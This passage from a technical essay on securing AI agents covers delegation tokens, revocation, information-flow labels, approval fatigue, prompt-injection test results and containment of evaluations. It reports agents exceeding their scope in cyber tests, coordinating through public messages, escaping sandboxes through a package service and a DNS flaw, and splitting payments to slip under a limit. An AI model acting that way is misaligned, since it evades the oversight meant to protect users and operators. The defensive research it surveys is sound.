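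But the rule also lets the assistant pass on everything it has, including permission to email Maria. Containment sets only an upper limit, and least privilege requires the assistant to delegate less. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving a sub-agent only the tools, data and contacts it needs for its part of the work. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that organisations should limit how many times authority can be passed on.

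The rule has to apply to each delegation separately. Suppose the reviewing agent also works for a billing assistant that lets it read invoices. Its total authority is now larger than either sender's, although each delegation was properly contained. If it used the invoice access while reviewing the report, it would mix authority from two sources, as Hardy's compiler did. A separate token for each task, with its own subject and actor, lets the records service distinguish the two tasks.

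The reviewing agent could also bypass the rule by using its own rights. If an administrator has given it permission to send email, the assistant's narrow delegation doesn't remove that permission. The mail service would have to identify the request as part of the report task and reject the agent's own permission as authorization for it.

### Credentials that can only be narrowed

In 2014, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced macaroons, tokens that enforce containment with cryptography. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction, called a caveat, but can't remove one.

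The document service starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier *n*. It computes a signature with HMAC, a function that is easy to calculate with the right key and impractical to reverse. Each new caveat *c* produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂)

Suppose the service adds the caveat *c*₁, "the approved folder and the draft only, until 17:00", and gives the assistant *n*, *c*₁ and *s*₁. Before delegating, the assistant narrows the token by adding *c*₂, "read the draft only", which it can do without contacting the service. It then hands over *n*, both caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₁. The reviewing agent could add a third caveat, but it can't remove the second because it would need *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. When the reviewing agent asks for the draft, the service recalculates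 the chain from *K* and checks that the request meets every caveat.

This guarantee covers only the token. Nothing forces the assistant to add *c*₂, and if it passes on its own macaroon without it, the reviewing agent gets access to the whole approved folder. Zhou and Zhang note that in some systems a model may choose the scope, in which case the cryptography enforces whatever scope the model chose. The service also has to understand each caveat, and no caveat controls what the reviewing agent does with a draft it has read.

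The tokens alone also cannot enforce a shared limit. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates to two purchasing agents with a limit of one item each. Both obey their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which they reserve the item before buying it. Checking the record and making the reservation must be a single indivisible step.

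Retries can also cause an agent to exceed the limit. A service can detect a repeated order if it has the same identifier as the first, but an agent whose request times out may rewrite the order or switch to another shop, so the two orders no longer match.

### Withdrawing authority from working agents

A user who cancels the report needs more than a way to invalidate one token, because the effect of revocation depends on how far each action has got. The following distinctions are mostly Zhou and Zhang's, applied to the report:

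| State of the work | What revocation does | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant hasn't opened a record | Blocks the read | Nothing |
| The record's text is already in the prompt | Blocks further reads | Limits on how the text is used and released |
| The email is in the assistant's own queue | Blocks it if the system checks again before sending | That second check |
| The mail service has accepted the email | Doesn't cancel it | A cancellation request to the mail service |
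| The request timed out and its outcome is unknown | Blocks a retry | A query to find out whether the email went |
| Maria has received the report | Nothing | The information can't be recalled |

Shared agents make it hard to decide whose authority should end. If the user withdraws the report assistant's delegation to the reviewing agent, the billing assistant should still be able to use that agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegations as arrows in a graph that starts from trusted sources of authority. For a given permission, an agent remains authorised as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents with such a path in graph *G*, then withdrawing arrow *e* should remove authority from:

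reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

When a delegation is withdrawn, an agent loses the permission only if every chain of authority leading to it included that delegation. Suppose A and B each authorise C to read a file, and C authorises D. If A withdraws, C and D both keep access through B. A system that revoked everything downstream of A's delegation would wrongly cut off both. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends invalidating all downstream delegations, which works when each agent has one source of authority but leaves unclear what should happen when an agent has several.

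The opposite error can happen when C's only authority came from A and another company runs D. C and D should both lose access, but if A's company updates only its own records, D will keep working.

If A and B withdraw at the same time, C has no path left. But a system that checks each withdrawal separately will revoke nothing, because each check counts the other path as still existing. In about 21% of 39,991 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, checking separately missed at least one agent that should have been revoked.

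Liu and colleagues also tested 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, an agent had more than one source of authority. Cutting off everything downstream gave the right result in 35.7% of 1,960 withdrawals, and stopping at the company's boundary did so in 49.0%. VERA was right every time, as expected, because its rule defines the right result. The other two figures are more informative, but they come from controlled workflows and don't measure how often real companies would face the problem.

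The rule also works only when any one source of authority is enough. A payment that requires approval from two managers should stop if either withdraws approval, so it needs a different rule.

VERA doesn't solve the problem of delay, since an agent can't act on a withdrawal that hasn't reached it. Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for *v*(TTL + δ) operations under outdated authority, where *v* is the rate of operations, TTL is how long a service relies on a stored permission and δ is the delivery delay. In an invented example, an agent making two calls a second, with a stored permission lasting 60 seconds and a delivery delay of 5 seconds, could make 130 calls after the user cancels. Cutting the stored permission to 10 seconds would reduce that to 30 but require more frequent checks.

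A credential can become unsafe to use even if nobody has revoked it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) points out that a security incident earlier in a chain can undermine a credential that is still valid further down. If injected text has misled the report assistant, the reviewing agent's token will pass every check until someone connects it to the injection.

### NIST's advice and current protocols

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, is the sequel on principles for durable agent identity announced in the August post. Both are staff blog posts, so neither is binding. NIST's formal guidelines, finalised on 15 September, are narrower and address protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

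In August, NIST argued that organisations can already issue short-lived, tightly scoped tokens and should build on existing standards instead of waiting for new ones. That is right for most of the basics within one company, but less so when authority passes through several agents or organisations.

| Aim | Available now | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Identify each agent separately | SPIFFE, for company systems | Consumer agents, for which standards work is at an early stage |
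| Replace static keys | OAuth tokens with an audience and a short expiry | Services that accept only keys |
| Make stolen tokens useless | DPoP | Misuse by the agent that holds the token and its key |
| Limit a particular action | Rich Authorization Requests | Services have to understand and enforce the details |
| Keep the user and the agent visible along a chain | OAuth token exchange, which can preserve both identities | Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry the context and narrowed authority along the whole chain |
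| Withdraw one delegation across companies | OAuth revocation at the server that issued the token | A shared rule and prompt delivery, since VERA is a prototype |

These standards are harder to apply to agents on people's own computers. Many developers prefer to run agents locally under their own accounts, so the agents are again using a person's login. NIST recommends confining such agents in a sandbox or other hardened software.

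Even a well-designed token system can fail if an agent asks its user for a password. MCP's *elicitation* feature lets software ask the user for more information during a task. MCP's rules warn against using it for sensitive information, but a user in a hurry may still type in a password. NIST concludes that the secure option must also be the easy one for consumers, or they will keep sharing their credentials.

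## Harm from actions that are permitted

An agent can cause harm even if a policy check correctly approves every call it makes, because some harms only arise from several calls together.

Suppose an office assistant can read calendars, room bookings and the staff directory, which are open to everyone in the company. The head of personnel is meeting an employment lawyer three times this week, and someone has booked the largest room for Friday and invited only one department. If someone asks it to summarise the week, the assistant could write that the department is about to close, even though none of the facts it used was confidential. Surapani and colleagues call this *aggregation* and compare it to an old database problem in which someone can work out a protected figure from a series of harmless queries.

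Payments can add up in a similar way. An invoice agent that can pay up to $500 at a time without approval can spend $9,800 in twenty payments of $490. A fraudster may have sent twenty invoices, or the agent may have split one large bill after the check refused it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give a third case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An injected instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv, which it proposes to email to the auditor. The email tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

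### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* is designed for cases like the auditor's. It attaches labels to data and checks them before the data leaves. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how this works for agents:

1. Each piece of data gets two labels when it enters the system. One records whether its source is trusted, and the other lists who may read it.
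2. Anything derived from several inputs gets the strictest combination of their labels. It is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and its readers are only those who may read every input.
3. Before a call sends data out, software checks that every recipient is on the list of readers.

If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, and *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, then:

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

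Suppose the user and the finance team may read both the raw invoice rows and a cover note, but the auditor may read only the cover note. Only the user and the finance team may read a file that combines the two, so the check blocks emailing it to the auditor.

The same rule, if applied strictly, would also block the summary totals, because they derive from the raw rows. The company would need a trusted program that adds up the rows and has permission to give the result a wider list of readers. Deliberately relaxing the rule in this way is called *declassification*, and somebody has to decide in advance where to allow it.

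The second step is very imprecise with language models. Any text in the prompt may have influenced what the model wrote, so the software has to assume that all of it did. After an assistant reads one email from an outsider, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and it may be unable to take any consequential action for the rest of the session.

Some systems use a looser release rule. Kolluri and colleagues, for example, allow a call to send data if every recipient may read it, or if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send it. This rule stops an injected instruction from stealing data, but it doesn't stop an agent from attaching the wrong confidential file by mistake.

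### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, keep untrusted text away from the agent that can act on it. Their system, PFI, has a trusted agent with the user's full permissions and an untrusted agent with few or none. Suppose a user wants the date and location of a conference emailed to a colleague:

1. The trusted agent searches the web. PFI stores the page it finds and shows the agent only a placeholder, such as #DATA1.
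2. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent to extract the date and location from #DATA1. An injected instruction on the page could mislead the untrusted agent, but that agent can't send email or open the user's private files.
3. The answers come back as two more placeholders, which the trusted agent puts in its email.
4. Untrusted text is now about to enter a call that the untrusted agent could not have made. PFI shows the user the text, its source and its destination, and asks whether to proceed.
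5. If the user agrees, PFI replaces the placeholders with the real text and sends the email.

PFI also asks before the trusted agent follows instructions found in untrusted text, such as an installation guide.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models from 2024, on AgentDojo and on a set of shell-command tasks from another benchmark, AgentBench. Besides injected instructions, they added attacks that contained only false information or a phishing link, which an agent might pass on in good faith. In the shell tasks, the attacker could plant files in a shared folder but had no access to the user's private one. These are the results for GPT-4o:

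| | AgentDojo, no protection | AgentDojo, PFI | Shell tasks, no protection | Shell tasks, PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which an attack succeeded | 81.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tasks completed | 81.4% | 61.9% | 89.5% | 68.4% |
| Tasks completed with no successful attack | 12.4% | 61.9% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Alerts to the user per task | 0 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.05 |

The zeros depend on a generous definition of success, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI alerted the user. This matters little for injected instructions that never reach the trusted agent, but it does matter for a phishing link in an email draft, because PFI relies on the user to notice the link.

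PFI also tracks where data came from rather than how sensitive it is. In one of the paper's examples, PFI raises no alert when the agent emails the user's calendar to a colleague, because the user has marked the calendar as trusted. In the auditor case, PFI would probably stop the injected note from steering the trusted agent, but it would not raise an alert if an agent attached trusted raw rows by mistake.

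PFI lowered the task completion rate by about 20 percentage points on each benchmark. It also increased the running time by 63% on AgentDojo and more than tripled it on the shell tasks. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that PFI failed but the unprotected agent completed. In 76% of them, the model had misused the placeholders or sent the untrusted agent a badly formed query. Newer models may make these mistakes less often.

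### Ways to continue after a block

Reading more data can only make a session's labels stricter, so an agent can't remove a block by reading more. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) designed *APPA*, a successor to earlier label systems, around this problem. APPA calculates the label a session would have after a proposed call and checks that label before the call runs. This matters for tools that read and send in one step, such as one in their tests that reads a confidential ledger and emails it. Checking the session's current label would miss the confidential data because the tool hasn't read the ledger yet.

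When APPA blocks a call, it searches for approved ways to proceed:

- A person or program with the right authority can approve that exact call, which gives no permission for later ones.
- A trusted program can remove the sensitive parts.
- The agent can complete a required earlier step.
- A temporary branch of the agent can read the risky material and return only an answer from a fixed set, so the main session keeps its label.

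The temporary branch limits what an attacker can pass back, but a malicious page can still make the branch choose the wrong answer. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that can answer only yes or no when asked whether a draft is approved for external release. A wrong "yes" is enough to let confidential data out, so the software also has to check that the source has authority to answer.

In 6,600 test episodes, agents using APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that tested its protection. If those 1,320 episodes were independent random samples, the true attack success rate would probably be below about 0.23%. Real attackers adapt to a defence, so this result is weak evidence about attacks outside the benchmarks.

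### Limits over a whole session

Labels don't help with the twenty small payments, because nothing is wrong with the data in any of them. The policy check needs a running total. If *S* is the amount already spent or reserved and *B* is the budget, it should allow a payment *a* only if:

*S* + *a* ≤ *B*

With a budget of $2,000, the invoice agent could make four payments of $490, and the check would refuse the fifth. The check has to count spending across the whole task or account, since otherwise the agent could start a new session and spend the budget again. Zhou and Zhang point out that when a payment times out, releasing its share of the budget could allow overspending if the payment went through, while holding it indefinitely could block useful work.

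A session can also have *forbidden combinations*, such as emailing anyone outside the company after opening the payroll folder. APPA logs completed actions and can allow an action only if an earlier one did or didn't happen. Log entries are never removed, so once the agent has opened the folder, only someone with authority to waive the rule can allow the email.

Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that combines a session's history with a record of which files each new file came from. They ran it with two small models on simulated office tasks. When the monitor could block calls, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other. In a separate test, the full monitor detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 20% without its memory of those steps.

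None of this solves the case of the department closure. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements. The only requirement that no family fully met was *aggregation bounds*, meaning limits on how an agent may combine information, based on what its task needs. They therefore list it among the main unresolved gaps, and argue that it needs a new kind of reasoning about sequences of actions rather than an improvement to existing mechanisms.

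The labels described above show why. If everyone in the company may read each of three sources, everyone may read all three, so the assistant's conclusion gets the most permissive label possible. A rule against combining certain sources would work only if somebody had predicted that the combination would be harmful. Ten sources have 1,013 combinations of two or more, almost all harmless, and users want an assistant partly because it can combine them. A budget is easier to enforce because software can add up payments, whereas there is no comparable unit for how much information a task justifies knowing.

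The ratings cover only the literature that Surapani and colleagues reviewed. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks session history and budgets and rejects prohibited combinations, but its guarantee holds only if someone has already written adequate restrictions.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

PFI, APPA and many simpler systems send difficult decisions to a person, so their protection depends partly on how often that person notices a problem.

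Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

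Anthropic measured the failure rate more directly by giving a coding exercise to 1,053 paid testers who did not know which behaviour was under study. The experiment replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results in support of an automated alternative, and people may be more careful with their own projects than with an exercise. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many.

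Better information seems to help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review agents' requests, half of them unsafe, through one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
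| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Reviewers did better with the statement of combined effect than with the log, but the difference could be due to chance, and the statement didn't help with violations that passed through several files. Half the requests they reviewed were unsafe. In real use unsafe requests would be much rarer, and people might well miss more of them.

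Poor prompts and frequent prompts can reinforce each other. *YOLO mode* is a common name for a setting that approves every action automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

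*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Even after refusing several requests, one interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent's next approach still respected the intended limit.

### Designs that ask less often

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to save people's attention for the requests that need it. The agent can read files freely and edit those in its project, where version control makes changes easy to review. A second model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

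In the experiment with paid testers, this system blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

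One approval can also cover several actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. Their agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to *endorse* the email as trusted and then carry out all ten items, instead of asking ten times. But if the email contains an injected eleventh item and the user misses it, the agent can carry that out too.

Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for later calls as long as its original conditions still hold. Those conditions have to stay narrow, because a general permission to run shell commands covers almost anything. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

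Surapani and colleagues would require fresh approval for external messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and software deployments, most of which are hard or impossible to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the approval prompt whether the user could reverse the action. In the auditor case, the email would need approval, but copying the raw rows into a file would not, because it is reversible. The prompt for the email therefore has to show where the attachment's contents came from, or the reviewer will see only a normal file going to an approved person.

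### The cost in blocked work

Critics can fairly object that labels and session limits prevent too much useful work. PFI's loss of about 20 points is substantial, and Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier label systems reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Hossain and colleagues' monitor had a much smaller effect with one model, lowering completion of legitimate tasks from 104 to 100 out of 120 (83.3%). But it blocks calls when evidence is missing, and completion fell to 76.7% when it could observe only part of the agent's activity. Many companies have incomplete records of what their agents do, so their results may be closer to the lower figure.

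Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because it allows the protected agent no human approvals but treats the unprotected one as if a person had approved everything it did. They propose measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. On AgentDojo, a basic label system cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks, because it required approval only for calls it couldn't show to be safe. Prudentia cut the number by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, an earlier label system, and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

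This reply is persuasive for an employer that would otherwise have a person approve every consequential action, especially since people do that job poorly. It is less persuasive for an employer that would otherwise have let the agent run unattended, because that employer loses the blocked tasks.

The losses also depend heavily on the task. Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark where the agent can choose its steps without reading untrusted text. The losses are likely to be larger when the next step depends on what an outsider wrote, as with a to-do list in an email. Injected instructions are also hardest to distinguish from real ones in these tasks. An employer could reasonably accept the losses for agents that read outside material and can also send data or money, and use lighter controls for other agents.

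## Testing agents before and after release

An employer deciding how tightly to control its agent needs to know how that agent behaves. The model's developer has usually published test scores, but those scores come from a set-up with different tools, permissions and instructions.

### Testing the whole agent

A useful test covers the model together with its tools, permissions, instructions and any policy check around it, because changing one of these can greatly affect the result. An explicit instruction made Mythos 5 far less likely to continue its attack, and Progent stopped most attacks on GPT-4o without changing the model.

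For the same reason, an employer can't use AISI's figures to determine how often Mythos 5 would overreach in an office. AISI tested the models in configurations that aren't commercially available. The office rate might well be lower, since nobody there has given the agent a hacking challenge, but an office agent may have access to payroll and a real mail account.

Sometimes the agent changes without the employer doing anything. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. Old test results no longer apply to that tool. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing a tool's code, specification and network traffic between versions.

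Testers also need detailed logs to work out afterwards what an agent did and on whose authority. Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by the chain of principals behind it, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the request came from. Testers would miss most of the failures described in the earlier sections if the log recorded only the tool's name.

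### Four measures that can disagree

Four measures cover most of what an employer needs to know:

- *Task success* is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the job.
- The *out-of-scope rate* is the share of runs in which it carries out an action outside its grant.
- The *false denial rate* is the share of legitimate calls that the controls refuse.
- The *harmful effects still possible* are those that the agent's credentials and checks would allow, whether or not any run produced them.

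Suppose a company tests the report assistant twice, with 300 runs each time. In the first test, the assistant has broad access to email and all three folders. In the second, it can read only the approved folder and email only Maria. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 97% | 92% |
| Out-of-scope rate | 0% | 0% |
| False denial rate | 0% | 3% |
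| Harmful effects still possible | Emailing any file to anyone, deleting all three folders | Emailing Maria an approved record she shouldn't have |

Broad access looks as good or better on the first three measures. It is still more dangerous, because one injected instruction could send the payroll folder to a stranger. The 300 runs didn't reveal this risk because the model never happened to try sending the folder.

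A direct test is a better way to find such effects than more runs. In a copy of the system, a tester can use the assistant's credential to attempt the forbidden call without involving the model. If the mail service rejects the call, it will reject the same call again as long as its rules stay the same. One direct attempt is therefore better evidence about the permission than hundreds of runs in which the model didn't attempt the call.

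Testers should count blocked attempts separately. Zhou and Zhang distinguish requests that the controls blocked, violations that went through, and permitted plans that the controls wrongly rejected. If the assistant tried to email outsiders in 20 of the 300 runs and the check stopped it every time, the out-of-scope rate would be zero, but the company would know from the 20 blocked attempts how much it depends on that check.

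Grading the runs is hard because an agent can do the same job in several legitimate ways. A grader that checks for one particular sequence of steps will mark down an agent that took another. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend giving each task an explicit grant of access and checking the recorded effects against independently written rules.

They also point out that a smooth run leaves some of the controls untested. A tester has to cause problems deliberately, for example by withdrawing an approval halfway through, changing Maria's address, making a service time out, or letting two agents compete for the same budget.

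### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes *n* runs with no out-of-scope action. If its true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. An agent that overreaches in 1% of runs would produce 300 clean runs about 5% of the time. At 10,000 reports a year, a 1% rate means 100 violations a year. A company that wants a bound of 0.1% needs 3,000 clean runs.

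The rule gives a bound for one agent, doing one mix of tasks, in runs that don't affect each other. The AISI incident shows what happens when those conditions fail. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, but that figure combines seven models. The upper bounds below come from AISI's counts by the standard binomial method, as if all the runs had been independent:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
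|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 13% |
| Other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 7% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 14% |

The pooled 8.2% doesn't describe any of these models, and it depends on how often AISI ran each one. Another hundred clean runs of the five models that had only clean runs would have cut the pooled rate to 4.5% without making Mythos 5 any safer. The 7% upper bound for those five is also too low to apply to any single model. Split evenly, their 44 runs come to about nine per model, and nine clean runs are consistent with a rate as high as 28%.

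The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. So some of the ten runs may have gone wrong partly because an earlier one did. AISI's count is still a reliable record of what happened in July, but weak evidence of what the next independent run would do.

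A standard correction shows how much dependence can matter. If runs come in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how alike the runs within a group are (0 for independent, 1 for identical), then *n* runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 300 clean runs in groups of ten that share a memory. With ρ at 0.2 they are worth about 107 runs, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.8%. If every run in a group does the same thing, they are worth 30 runs and the bound is about 10%. Testers can avoid most of this by resetting accounts, files and memory between runs.

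### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose their attacks at random. A test in which 300 injections fail is evidence only about those 300 injections.

The standard illustration is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which is now almost two years old. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body within NIST, published it in January 2025, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI uses *agent hijacking* to mean prompt injection through the data an agent reads. Its testers used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

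The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks aimed at the same agent, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. The 11% rate therefore mostly reflected the age of the earlier attacks. CAISI concluded that evaluations have to keep adapting. NIST also released *AgentDojo-Inspect*, its extended version of the benchmark, so that others could run similar tests.

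When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools. If every attack had independently had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. So some attacks must have worked nearly always and others hardly ever, and testers should report results for each attacker's goal as well as the average.

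Repeating an attack has a larger effect when each attempt is unlikely to work. If each email has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success.

The closest counterpart from 2026 is a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and has co-authors from CAISI, AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Gray Swan counted 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. CAISI presents the competition as part of the same line of work as its 2025 tests, and says that in its own evaluation DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than leading US ones.

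*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Over 60,000 of them, about one in thirty, produced a policy violation. That rate can't be compared directly with CAISI's 81%, because competitors submit many experiments that fail, while CAISI's testers reported the best attack they had. The competitions are good evidence that determined people will find attacks that work, but they don't give an employer a success rate to plan around. The March 2026 results also predate the models on sale by the end of that year.

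### A staged pipeline

A stricter process than most companies use would require an agent to pass each of seven stages. The numbers in this version are examples for the report assistant, and an employer would replace them with its own.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission inventory | Staff list everything the assistant's credentials can do, including through general-purpose tools | Every permission has a task that needs it, and direct attempts at forbidden calls fail |
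| 2. Contained tests | The assistant works on invented records in a sealed copy of the system, with deliberate timeouts and withdrawn approvals | No out-of-scope action in 3,000 independent runs, and false denials below 3% |
| 3. Adversarial tests | Skilled attackers plant instructions in the records and adapt after each failure | No attack gets data to anyone except Maria, even when the model follows the instruction |
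| 4. Trial with reversible actions | The assistant uses real records, but its emails wait in a queue and its edits go to copies | Reviewers find no email that should not go out, and staff have undone every kind of change in practice |
| 5. Limited release | Twenty employees use it, with a daily cap on emails | 300 real tasks without an out-of-scope action, and a drill in which staff stop the assistant within five minutes |
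| 6. Live monitoring | Software compares each call with the task and alerts somebody who can stop the run | The monitor catches violations that staff plant at regular intervals |
| 7. Re-testing | Any change of model, tool, permission or instruction sends the assistant back to the first stage it affects | The assistant passes again before the change reaches users |

The inventory comes first because it takes little work and makes the later stages easier. Once staff remove the assistant's permission to delete folders, nobody has to run thousands of tests to estimate how often it deletes one.

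The condition for the adversarial stage is about what reaches the outside world. A company can't show that a model will never follow an injected instruction, and the competitions suggest that models sometimes do. The company has a much better chance of showing that a misled model can't email a stranger, because that depends on the credential and the policy check.

The fourth stage requires care in deciding which actions are reversible. Staff can restore an edited file from a copy but can't recall a sent report, so a person has to approve every message before it goes out. The 300 real tasks in the fifth stage support only the 1% bound, which is ten times weaker than the bound from the contained tests. They are still useful because real employees make requests that no tester thought of.

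OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the developer's most advanced models, is a precedent for the last stage. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk, and it reconsiders the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. An employer whose assistant gets a new tool every few weeks can't wait six months, so it has to test the assistant after each change.

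### Containing the test itself

Tests of dangerous behaviour can cause the damage they are meant to detect, as AISI's nearly did. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October 2026 AISI had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It was resuming most of its work, and it promised to check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

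In the July 2026 breakout, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a service for downloading software packages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another also used the service to exchange messages. A shared service like this can therefore defeat containment and make test runs dependent on one another, which weakens any statistics drawn from them.

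OpenAI now trains its frontier models inside three layers of containment: a sandbox, a virtual machine around the job, and a boundary that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. That seems a sensible way to find weaknesses, as long as the models doing the testing are also contained.

A second escape, on 20 September, is more useful for judging response times. An agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This would have made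 little difference in September, because most of the delay came before anybody gave the order. The more important change is probably that the job now stops automatically when internet access is detected.

An employer can test a report assistant without three layers and a cluster boundary, but the test does need invented records, a mail server that doesn't send its messages on, credentials that don't work on the real systems, and someone watching who can stop the run.

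### Release reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence doesn't meet its standard.

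OpenAI's safeguards change with the model's access. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 describes two kinds of test before internal deployment. Some check for a specific failure, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, including attacks by an automated system, and reviews the alerts from internal deployment. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

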